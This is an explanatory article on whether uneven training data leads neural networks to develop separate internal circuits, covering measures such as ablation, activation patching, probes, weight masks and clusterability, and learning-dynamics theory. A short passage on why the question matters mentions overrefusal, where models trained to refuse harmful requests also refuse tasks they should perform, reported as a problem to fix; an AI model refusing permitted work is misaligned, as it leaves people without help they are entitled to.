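# Does imbalanced training data give neural networks modular or disentangled internal circuits?

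## What the claim says, and what counts as imbalance and as modularity

A neural network that learns several tasks may handle them with separate internal parts or with shared ones. This arrangement develops during training, so it may depend on which examples the network sees, in what amounts and in what order. Training data is imbalanced when it contains unequal amounts of different tasks, classes or kinds of example, either throughout training or during part of it.

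*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, July 2026) claims that imbalance favours separation. In small networks that first saw mostly one task and only later an even mix of two, the tasks came to depend on different circuits. In networks that saw an even mix throughout, both tasks ran through a common pathway. The paper suggests that uneven schedules may be "an important tool for promoting disentangled representations". It also describes the separate circuits as partially overlapping, and it leaves open whether the effect occurs in larger models, which have to learn many tasks at once.

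To judge the evidence for this claim, we need to know what the networks consist of, what kind of imbalance is meant, and what "separate" means. The literature uses "imbalance" and "separate" loosely.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector, that is the input to the next layer.

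Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The network processes a small batch of examples, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs were. The training program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. The loss is an average over the batch, so a kind of example that fills nine tenths of the batch supplies nine tenths of the terms in the average. This is how the proportions in the data affect the weights. But the terms shrink as the network gets the examples right, so the majority's influence on the weights can weaken during training.

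Most of the relevant recent experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token's position. Every layer adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of networks, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a shared channel through which the other parts exchange information. Two components in each layer read from it and write to it:

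after attention = stream + Attention(stream)

after feed-forward = after attention + FeedForward(after attention)

The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several parallel attention heads. Each head scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one, then copies a blend of information from those positions to the current one. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units (512 units for a vector of 128 numbers in the networks of Bruijns and colleagues), applies the nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the heads to routers, with the feed-forward layers refining the information the heads deliver.

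Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the input's vector and the outputs of all the components. Researchers can therefore measure how much a given block contributed to an answer, or remove its contribution and see which abilities get worse.

A circuit is the set of components, with their connections, that carries out a particular computation. This definition doesn't specify how large the components are. Barez and colleagues allow them to be whole attention or feed-forward blocks, or something as fine as a single direction in a layer's activity. Two tasks can share an attention block but rely on different heads inside it, so circuits that look shared at one level of detail may look separate at a finer one.

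### Four kinds of imbalance

The simplest kind of imbalance is constant skew, in which tasks are mixed in unequal proportions that stay the same throughout training. Bruijns and colleagues tried this in a side experiment with two tasks at 15:85. The balanced counterpart is a constant 50:50 mixture.

Their main experiment used a training schedule, also called a curriculum, in which the mixture changes along the way. It started at 90:10, stayed there for ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), slid in a straight line to 50:50 over the next eighty, and ended with thirty epochs of even training. A network on this schedule finishes on the same mixture as an evenly trained one. Averaged over all 120 epochs, however, it has seen about twice as much of one task as of the other, so the schedule changes the order of the data and the totals at the same time. The two need not go together.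 In the same authors' second experiment, on an artificial language with rules, the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% under one schedule and stayed at 40% under the other, and the totals matched. (The "balanced" condition there was itself a 40:60 mixture. The label meant that the proportions held steady, and equal amounts had nothing to do with it.)

Imbalance can also lie inside a single task. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. A model can take a shortcut by checking only whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 15, 2 and 5, the sum is 33 and the largest number is 15, both odd, so the shortcut gives the right label. If the 15 becomes 14 and the 5 becomes 6, the sum is still 33, but the largest number is now even, so the shortcut gives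 the wrong label. Chou and Hoang vary r, the share of training examples for which the shortcut is right, so at r = 0.9 it works for 90% of them.

In this setting, the data is "balanced" when the shortcut carries no information, which happens at r = 1/2 with two possible labels and r = 1/3 with three. This is an unusual meaning, because the labels themselves can be equally common at every r. The network may separate a shortcut from a rule, which are two ways of answering the same question. Bruijns and colleagues instead had two tasks with different answers.

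Nobody sets the proportions in ordinary text. A few words, facts and topics appear constantly and most appear rarely, a pattern called Zipf's law when it concerns words. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes in the long tail rare diseases, languages with little text online, local court procedure and history seldom discussed on the web. They note that the expected weight change from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the training text, and that changes from common material often overwrite the few that a rare fact produces.

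The long tail differs from the other cases because frequency falls gradually, which leaves no two distinct groups to compare. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark for rare words, covers words that appear more than 512 times in the training data down to words that appear once. There is also no natural "even" version of a language to train on as a control, so researchers often have to compare frequent and rare material within one model. But rare material differs from frequent material in other ways too. Badhe and colleagues point out, for instance, that the software that splits text into tokens breaks rare names and words from small languages into more pieces than common English words. A difference in how the network stores the two could come from their frequency or from how they are split.

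### Specialised, modular, disentangled

A unit or component is specialised if it matters much more for one task or kind of input than for others. A network is modular if its tasks depend on largely separate circuits, so that if one task's circuit is damaged, the network can still do the others. Representations, the patterns of activity that encode information in the network, are disentangled if different tasks or factors lie along nearly perpendicular directions, even if they share units.

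The activity of a layer with two units is a point in a plane with one axis per unit, and a "direction" in that plane specifies how active each unit is relative to the other. Suppose such a layer has to carry a signal of strength a for task A and one of strength b for task B. The obvious arrangement gives unit 1 the value a and unit 2 the value b. All three words apply to this arrangement, because both units are specialised, removing one unit harms only one task, and the two directions are perpendicular, as the axes are.

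Now turn the arrangement through 45°, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, do with a pair of features to make a similar point:

unit 1 = (a + b)/√2

unit 2 = (a − b)/√2

Each unit responds equally to both tasks, so neither is specialised. The representation is still as disentangled as before, because the directions for A and B remain perpendicular and a later layer can recover a exactly by adding the two units and dividing by √2. Silencing unit 1 breaks both tasks. The same calculation then returns (a − b)/2 for task A, and the matching one for task B returns (b − a)/2, so each task gets half of its own signal with half of the other's mixed in. But removing all activity along A's direction, across both units, eliminates A and leaves B unchanged.

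Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network's computation can be modular even when its single units are not specialised, and that researchers have confused the lack of specialised units with a lack of modularity. They distinguish three levels of modularity. Unit-level modularity requires the tasks to occupy different units. Orthogonal modularity requires only that some rotation of the layer's activity reveal separate subspaces (groups of directions). Linear modularity also allows stretching, so the directions need not be perpendicular. A network that is modular at one level is also modular at the levels after it. By these definitions, the turned network would be modular at the orthogonal and linear levels but not at the unit level.

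Saha and colleagues found subspaces of this kind for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models, where the same units took part in both. Their evidence for those models is that each subspace groups similar items correctly. They cancelled a subspace only in recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input step by step, and the corresponding task then failed.

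A network can also have specialised units without being modular. If a third unit amplifies both signals, the first two can stay as specialised as before, but losing the third stops both tasks. In a transformer, the attention block might handle task A and the feed-forward block task B, while both write along the same directions in the residual stream. They must eventually do so if the two tasks share the same set of possible answers. Bruijns and colleagues use "disentangled" both for tasks that depend on different blocks and for task representations that are nearly at right angles in the stream. They report both, but evidence for one would not have established the other.

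Earlier papers draw different distinctions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, separate structural modularity (how the wiring is divided) from functional specialisation (how the work is divided), and note that functional specialisation has no universally agreed definition. They found that two densely wired sub-networks took on different functions only when almost no connections joined them, and that a moderate number of connections was enough to entangle them. A transformer's residual stream connects every component to all later ones, so any modularity in a transformer must be functional. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looks for modules among the weights. It treats specialisation (different functions use different weights) and reuse (the same function uses the same weights wherever it comes up) as separate properties, each a matter of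 degree.

Superposition, which is easy to confuse with the rotation above, means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions must overlap. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of five features in two dimensions, each at 72° to its neighbours. Reading off one feature then picks up about 0.31 of an adjacent one whenever both are present. Rotating a two-feature layer can be undone without loss, but no rotation can make five directions in a plane perpendicular to one another. A unit that responds to several things could result from either rotation or superposition, and Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

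### Why the answer matters

If a model's abilities sit in separable circuits, developers may be able to remove, edit or study one ability without harming the others. Bruijns and colleagues have in mind reducing overrefusal, where models trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse tasks they should still perform. A plausible cause is that refusal shares circuits with those tasks.

Some separation seems to exist in trained language models. According to *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), several studies have located small fractions of a model's weights whose removal impairs one capability while largely sparing general language ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead builds in the separation from the start by dedicating chosen attention heads and feed-forward units to the knowledge that developers want to remove later. If the timing of the data alone produced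 some of this separation, it would be easy to add to such methods.

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), however, argues that methods that change only a located set of weights assume such sets are cleanly separable, but that superposition rules this out because any weights that serve the target ability also affect general features. This conflicts with the removal studies less than it first appears to, because "largely sparing" describes test scores, and a model can keep its scores while undergoing many small internal changes.

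Finding a circuit does not guarantee that we can control it either. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes capabilities by disabling the attention heads that support them, but cites earlier work in which editing the located weights was not always the most effective way to change a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that an explanation may capture one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. If one pathway is disabled, the model can still produce the behaviour through another.

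## How separation inside a network is measured

No single measurement can settle whether two tasks are separate inside a network, because a model can keep up a behaviour through a second pathway. Researchers combine several measurements, and the results do not always agree. To illustrate the differences, this section uses an invented example, a small transformer that performs two tasks, A and B. Each task has 50 possible answers, so guessing gives 2% accuracy, and the trained network reaches 98% on both. The example uses only the attention block and the feed-forward block of the last layer.

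### Removing a part

The most direct test is ablation, which removes a part's contribution to see which task suffers. Suppose it gives these accuracies:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 98% | 98% |
| Attention block removed | 10% | 90% |
| Feed-forward block removed | 94% | 50% |

A simple specialisation score is the difference between a block's two losses divided by their sum. Removing the attention block costs 88 points on A and 8 on B, so its score is (88 − 8)/(88 + 8) = 0.83. The feed-forward block gets (4 − 48)/(4 + 48) = −0.85. A score of 1 would mean that only A suffers, and −1 that only B does. The score ignores how large the damage is, though. A block whose removal costs 0.9 points on A and 0.1 on B gets 0.8, although neither task really needs it. (Studies of multilingual models use a different score, based on entropy, for how evenly a unit responds to different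 languages.)

The first removal alone would not prove much, because A might simply be the more fragile task. The second removal rules this out, since there B suffers and A hardly does. This crossed pattern is a double dissociation, which neuroscientists regard as the gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separate machinery. Saha and colleagues turn it into an index:

DDI = (smaller of the two intended losses) − (larger of the two unintended losses)

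Negative results count as 0. In the invented network, the intended losses are 0.88 and 0.48 and the unintended ones are 0.08 and 0.04, so the index is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the removed activity. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the part's average activation over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the average as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input, and later units used in both tasks work only if they receive at least 4 from it. Zero ablation then stops both tasks, so the unit looks like part of both circuits. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the average is also 5.

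In a study of data imbalance, the effect of replacing a part's activity with its average also depends on which inputs are averaged. If 90% of them come from task A, the average will be close to the part's usual activity on A. The replacement then disturbs A less than B, which makes the part look more specialised for B than it is.

### Direct contributions and backup pathways

Direct logit attribution does not remove anything. A logit is the score a network gives to one possible answer, and it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector. Since that vector is itself the sum of the components' outputs, the logit splits into one share per component. If the weights for the right answer are (1, 2) and the attention block writes (2, 1), the block's share is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. (Most transformers rescale the final vector first, so the split is exact only if the scaling factor stays fixed.)

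These shares leave out indirect effects. An early block may have a share of zero even if the attention block depends on information from it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared attribution with ablation, which includes indirect effects, in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. The two measures disagreed in most layers. For most prompts and layers, a component's direct share was larger than the damage from removing it, although one would expect ablation to show at least as much importance as attribution because it also includes indirect effects.

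This happened because other parts of the model compensated. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution to the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so it had not been trained to work with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour for single attention heads across model sizes and families, with many of the affected heads in later layers, and finds that the repair is imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in the Hydra study at about 70%. At that rate, if a head normally adds 10 to the right answer's logit, other parts make up 7 and ablation lowers the logit by only 3.

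Backup can therefore make circuits look more separate than they are. Removing the attention block from the invented network lowers performance on task B by only 8 points. Task B may hardly use that block, or the feed-forward block that comes after it may be making up for the loss. In the second case, B normally uses both blocks. Comparing each component's share before and after the ablation would show which explanation is right.

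### Copying activity between runs

Activation patching replaces a part's activity with its activity from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". A first, clean run on this prompt gives "Paris", and the researcher saves the internal activity. A second run uses a corrupted prompt, such as one about the Colosseum. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but puts back one part's activity from the clean run. If the answer becomes "Paris" again, that part carries the relevant information. The size of the effect is

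recovery = (patched − corrupt)/(clean − corrupt)

where each term is the accuracy, or another measure of performance, in that run. Suppose that the invented network gets 98% on clean examples of task B and 2% on corrupted ones. Restoring the feed-forward block raises accuracy to 74%, a recovery of (74 − 2)/(98 − 2) = 0.75. Restoring the attention block raises it to 50%, a recovery of 0.50.

The attention block can thus restore half of the lost accuracy by itself, yet removing it lowered B's accuracy by only 8 points. A part can be partly sufficient without being necessary. The two recoveries add up to more than 1 because the blocks provide overlapping ways to reach the same answer.

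Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying clean activity into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, whereas copying corrupted activity into a clean run tests necessity. If either of two parts is enough for the behaviour, the first test detects both and the second detects neither. If the behaviour needs both parts, the results are reversed. Bruijns and colleagues copied clean activity into corrupted runs, so their recovery fractions measure sufficiency. They tested necessity separately, with mean ablation.

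Their corrupted inputs kept the question but changed the worked examples before it to indicate the other task. This works well for finding where the network handles the two tasks differently, but poorly for finding what they have in common, because patching detects only parts whose activity differs between the two prompts. If both tasks share a step that works identically in each, copying its activity from one run to the other changes nothing, so patching misses it.

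Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's vector. In the language model GPT-2 XL, noise made the effect of the most important feed-forward layers look two to five times as large as swapping did. They prefer swapping, since noise may push the model into states that never occur in normal use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining tests and counts the evidence for a circuit as strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it and the effect holds on new examples.

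### Probes and the angle between tasks

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some information from a network's activity. Bruijns and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream after each block to predict which of two tasks the network was performing. Accuracy near 50% means that the tasks aren't linearly separable at that point, though the information may still be there in a nonlinear form. High accuracy doesn't prove that the circuits are separate, because a single shared circuit could receive a label for the current task as input, and the probe would detect that label.

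The cosine between task directions measures how similar the activity is on the two tasks. For vectors u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v)/(|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. (Work on superposition extends this to many features, with measures of how far each feature's direction overlaps with the others.)

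Suppose that the invented network's final activity averages (6, 2) on task A and (6, −2) on task B. The dot product is 36 − 4 = 32 and both lengths are √40, so the cosine is 32/40 = 0.8. By this measure the tasks are entangled, but the ablations gave a clear double dissociation. The results are compatible because ablation shows which block each task depends on, whereas the cosine compares the activity after both blocks have written to the stream. Most of that activity is the 6 that the tasks share, which might only encode that an answer comes next. A probe would separate the tasks perfectly by the sign of the second number, provided that individual examples stay close to these averages.

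Subtracting the common average, (6, 0), leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), whose cosine is −1. With two tasks, the result is always −1 unless their averages are identical, so the subtraction does not help. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which vectors the researchers compared. Bruijns and colleagues took theirs from the stream after the last feed-forward block, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the task.

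Conversely, a probe and a cosine can both suggest neat separation between directions that a network does not depend on to make its decisions. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. In each network they found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal and the one that best predicted the colour signal. These directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation in the signals and were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.03. But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

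### Finding the weights a task uses

The measures so far require a candidate part to test, and learned weight masks are a way to search for one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber introduced these masks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They froze a trained network, gave each weight a switch, and trained only the switches on one task, with a penalty for every weight that stayed on. The weights still on after training form a subnetwork that can perform the task. Inverting the mask removes those weights, which shows whether the network can still perform the other task without them.

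Masks also let researchers count the weights that two tasks share. If task A uses 1,000 weights and task B uses 3,000, with 800 in common, the shared weights make up 25% of the 3,200 that either task uses and 80% of the smaller set. It is useful to report both percentages, as Csordás and colleagues do, because the 25% alone could suggest separate circuits even though A appears to be mostly a part of B.

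One of their experiments trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs and were equally frequent. In a feedforward network, removing the addition weights cut addition accuracy from 100% to 13% and multiplication accuracy to 69%. Removing the multiplication weights cut multiplication to 17% and addition to 20%. The double dissociation index for these figures is only 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing its weights damaged the other operation much more.

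In another experiment, a network had to add one pair of numbers and then a second pair, with separate inputs and outputs for each. It could have used one adder for both, but the two additions relied largely on different weights. Removing the weights for the first pair left 20% accuracy on that pair and 94% on the second. Removing the weights for the second pair left 21% accuracy on that pair and 92% on the first, giving an index of 0.71. Separation depended more on whether the tasks shared inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same calculation. Any comparison of even and uneven training has to keep that sharing constant, because separation caused by the task's layout could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the data.

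Csordás and colleagues used the same method to find class-specific weights in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They trained one mask on all ten classes and other masks that each left out one class. They kept the output layer's mask the same throughout, so the network could still predict the missing class. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60%, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, accuracy on the missing class fell by close to 100%. Without its aeroplane weights, the simple network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds and ships, which often have the same blue background.

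These networks developed class-specific weights even though the classes were balanced. However, the other nine classes may normally make some use of these weights too, because the penalty removes any weight they can do without. In the double-addition network, the researchers removed one pair's weights from the hidden layers but left the first and last layers whole. Accuracy stayed at about 90%, even on that pair. They suspect that the network contained several subnetworks that could each do the task. If so, a mask finds one sufficient set of weights, and others may remain.

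The measured amount of sharing also depends on the experiment's settings. If the penalty is too weak, unneeded weights stay on and the tasks seem to share more than they do, while too strong a penalty deletes weights that a task needs. Networks that are too small for their tasks also share more weights. A training schedule could change the amount of sharing simply by making a task easier to learn.

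### Clusters in the wiring

Graph modularity, Q, uses only the connections. It treats the network as a graph, divides the units into groups and compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number that chance would produce:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j/(2m)]

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of units i and j in the same group, including each unit paired with itself. A_ij is 1 if the two units connect and 0 if they don't, k_i is the number of connections unit i has, and m is the total number of connections. The second term is the expected number of connections between i and j if every unit kept its number of connections but its partners were random.

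Six units from the invented network form two groups of three. Each unit connects to the other two in its group, and one extra connection joins the groups, so six of the seven connections lie inside a group. Each group has half of all the connection ends, so the fraction expected inside groups by chance is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Q is the actual fraction minus the expected one, 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

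A network without modules can still have a positive Q. If the six units form a plain ring, there are no distinct groups, but splitting the ring into two runs of three keeps four of its six connections within a run, so Q = 4/6 − 1/2 = 0.17. The chance term in the formula applies to a grouping chosen in advance, but researchers usually search for the grouping with the highest Q, and that search finds a grouping with positive Q even in random wiring. They therefore need to run the same search on randomly rewired networks and compare the resulting Q values with the original network's.

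Q has no information about tasks, either. Both of the three-unit groups might take part in both A and B.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, replace Q with a measure better suited to weights of different sizes. Clusterability is the share of the total squared weight that lies inside clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters)/(sum of all squared weights)

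With k clusters of equal size, random wiring gives a C of about 1/k. When a clustering algorithm split an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier into two clusters, C was about 0.6, against 0.5 for random wiring. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, C was 0.60 with two clusters, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight. The last two are slightly below the random values of 0.25 and 0.125. The algorithm does not try every grouping, so better clusters may exist, but these results give little sign of modular wiring in ordinary models.

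The networks could have had such wiring. When Golechha and colleagues added a reward for clusterability to the loss function, two epochs of further training raised Pythia-70m's clusterability to 0.98 with two clusters and 0.95 with eight. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock) perfectly with every component fully clustered. In a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way with four clusters, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, as the researchers found by running the network with only that cluster switched on and then with only that cluster switched off. They also pruned the unneeded connections for each class, and the circuits that remained had, on average, 61% more parameters in an ordinary classifier than in the clustered one.

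Clusterability depends on which units the weights connect, so it can miss modules that lie along combinations of units. In the earlier two-unit layer with one task per unit, all the weight from the two signals lies inside the clusters, so C = 1. After the 45° rotation, all four weights are ±1/√2 and their squares are all 1/2. C therefore falls to 0.5, the value expected by chance, even though the two signals are as separable as before.

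### Modules that are not made of units

Saha and colleagues designed their method to find modules of this kind. It multiplies a layer's activity h by a matrix T that rearranges it into three blocks:

T h = [block for A, block for B, remainder]

The original network stays frozen while training adjusts T and a linear readout for each task, until the first block is enough to produce A's answers and the second is enough to produce B's. T may only reorder the units when measuring unit modularity. It may rotate the activity for orthogonal modularity, and may also stretch it for linear modularity. To test the result, the researchers run the network on new trials. At every time step, they apply T, set one block to zero, transform the activity back and let the network continue.

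They first applied this to recurrent networks with 256 units that had learned 11 tasks in random alternation. They compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the softplus activation function, 74% of units were specialised, meaning that their activity varied much more on one task than on the other. Only 30% were specialised in networks with the tanh function, which earlier work had concluded were not modular.

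For the softplus networks, the double dissociation index was 0.59 when the researchers ablated groups of units, 0.73 after rotation, and 0.70 after both rotation and stretching. For the tanh networks, it was 0.00 with groups of units and 0.08 after a search for a better grouping, but rotation raised it to 0.37 and adding stretching raised it to 0.47. The tanh networks therefore had modules that no selection of units could isolate. This matters when comparing training schedules, because a schedule that only turned the tasks' directions towards single units would raise the unit-level index without making the tasks any more separable.

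In the networks that judged motion or colour, even rotation revealed almost nothing, and only stretching worked. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour only to 84%. Removing the colour block lowered accuracy on colour to 56% and on motion only to 85%. The index was about 0.28, and it could not have been much above 0.37 because guessing already gives 50% accuracy on these decisions. Removing the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so both also relied on something outside their own blocks.

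A matrix with this much freedom might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Random matrices that stretched the activity by the same amounts gave an index of 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010, compared with 0.26 for the real matrices. The method also didn't separate tasks that overlap. When one task was the stimulus comparison and the other added a delay or a context rule to it, the index never exceeded about 0.05.

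For image and language models, the test was whether neighbouring items in a block shared the property that block was meant to represent. In the image model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block shared an image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7 with rotation alone and 1.1 with reordered units. In GPT-2 XL, reordering the units did nothing to separate grammar from meaning. With stretching, neighbours in the meaning block shared a sentence's grammar only about 5% as often as neighbours in the grammar block did. The main exception was the ResNet family of image models, where none of the three kinds of matrix separated style well.

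## What theory predicts about data proportions and separate circuits

Bruijns and colleagues connect their result to an older finding that networks trained by gradient descent learn in stages, starting with the strongest patterns in the data. They also cite evidence that skills a language model acquires at about the same time are close together in its residual stream. If an uneven mixture makes a network learn two tasks at different times, the network might therefore also build them in different places. The claim about learning in stages has a solid mathematical basis, but the link between when a task is learned and where it is built is much less secure.

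### Why frequent patterns come first

The basic result comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013). A deep linear network has several layers, but its units only add up their weighted inputs, without applying a nonlinear function. It can compute only what a single linear layer could, but it learns differently because the weights of successive layers multiply each other.

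Consider a single pattern that links one input to one output. Let a be the weight from the input to a hidden unit and b the weight from that unit to the output. The product u = ab measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and s is the strength of the pattern in the data. The error is ½(s − ab)², so gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

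Here τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight grows in proportion to the other one. If both start small and equal, the two equations combine into one:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is tiny, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. This gives an S-shaped curve with a long plateau before a sudden rise. The time u takes to get from a small value ε to within ε of s is approximately

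t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Doubling the strength of a pattern roughly halves its learning time. This assumes whitened inputs, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With a single layer and the same inputs, all patterns approach their final values at the same rate, so the order in which patterns are learned comes from depth.

A network can learn things in sequence even when its data is perfectly balanced, because some distinctions are stronger than others even when every item is equally common. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, give the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each equally common. The network learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish, because the first distinction explains more of the data.

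To see the effect of frequency alone, suppose that tasks A and B have separate inputs and outputs, and that every example contains only one of them. If a task makes up a share p of the examples, its input is also active in only that share, so the inputs are no longer whitened. The equation for that task becomes

τ du/dt = 2p × u(1 − u)

The final strength is now 1 for any p, and p affects only the speed of learning. At 50:50, both tasks take about 9.2τ to go from 1% to 99% of their final strength. At 90:10, task A takes 5.1τ and task B takes 46τ. When A reaches 99%, B has reached only about 3%.

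In this model, progress on a task depends only on how many of its examples the network has seen. Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs the equivalent of nine epochs of a task's examples to learn it. With an even mixture, it would learn both tasks at epoch 18. On the schedule Bruijns and colleagues used, which starts at 90:10 and slides towards 50:50, it would learn the majority task at epoch 10 and the other at epoch 50. If the mixture stayed at 90:10, it would learn the second task at epoch 90. Bruijns and colleagues did find that their networks learned the tasks one after the other on the schedule and together with the even mixture.

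In this model, the tasks end up equally separate whether the mixture is 90:10 or 50:50, because the full equations contain terms that push different patterns apart until their directions in the hidden layer are perpendicular. These directions are fixed only up to an arbitrary rotation, so each task may be spread over every hidden unit. The result is orthogonal modularity but not unit-level modularity. The proportions affect the final outcome only if the hidden layer has too few dimensions for all the patterns, in which case the network keeps the strongest ones.

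Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns. The formula roughly matched linear networks that started from small random weights, and networks with the nonlinear tanh function. They warn that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

### Reusing old units or recruiting new ones

A network that learns a second task may use parts that the first task left unused, or it may adapt what it learned for the first. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) studied which of these happens, using "teacher" and "student" networks. A teacher has fixed random weights and supplies the correct answers, which the student learns to reproduce. Each of the two tasks had its own teacher with one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units and separate output weights for each task, so it could have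 used a separate unit for each.

The student trained on the first task alone and then switched completely to the second. By the time of the switch, one of its units closely matched the first teacher and the other was almost inactive. What happened next depended on how similar the teachers were:

- When the teachers were unrelated, the inactive unit took on the second task and the first unit hardly moved.
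- When they were identical, the student went on using the first unit and left the other mostly idle.
- When they were partly similar, the student altered the first unit and also recruited the second. This did the most damage to the first task.

When a network learns a new task, a unit that already gives a partly correct answer receives a gradient that pulls it further towards that task. Lee and colleagues also found this tendency to reuse units in a two-layer network that classified pictures of clothing. They ablated each unit in turn and found that the more similar the two tasks were, the more the network relied on the same units for both.

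Lee and colleagues' student network never saw the first task again after the switch, whereas the schedule of Bruijns and colleagues always includes both tasks. In a further experiment closer to that schedule, Lee and colleagues fully interleaved the two tasks in the second phase. The earlier training helped if the tasks were unrelated or identical. If they were partly similar, resetting the network to random weights before learning both tasks worked better than continuing from the solution to the first.

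Copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last probably fall into this middle range, because both require the network to find a symbol and reproduce it. If so, a network that learns one task after the other could reuse some circuits and form some new ones, and the theory gives no reason to expect fully separate circuits.

### Initial weights and the other meaning of "imbalance"

The student could recruit a new unit only because the first task had left one inactive. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that whether this happens depends heavily on the network's initial weights.

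They analysed a linear network with two hidden units that both learn the same task. They describe the two units as being in a race. If one finishes learning before the other has properly begun, nothing remains for the slower unit to explain, so it stays inactive and the network is specialised. If the slower unit starts in time, the two share the task. For whitened inputs, the speed of each unit depends on

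k = √(4s² + λ²)

where λ is the square of the unit's outgoing weight minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. This quantity stays constant throughout training. With s = 1, a unit with λ = 0 has a k of 2 and a unit with λ = 3 has a k of about 3.6. The larger the faster unit's λ is compared with the slower unit's, the more likely the network is to specialise.

Jarvis and colleagues call λ "weight imbalance", a property of the network that is unrelated to imbalance in the training data. It can be large or zero whether the data is perfectly even or 99% one task. Their finding that weight imbalance favours specialisation is therefore not evidence that imbalanced data does.

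Their equations suggest that frequency doesn't affect the outcome of this race. When the inputs are not whitened, the second term under the root becomes λ²d², where d is the strength of the input's own variation. If a task has its own input and output, as before, and makes up a share p of the examples, then s = p and d = p, which gives k = p√(4 + λ²). Making the task rarer slows both units by the same factor, so the race takes longer but ends the same way.

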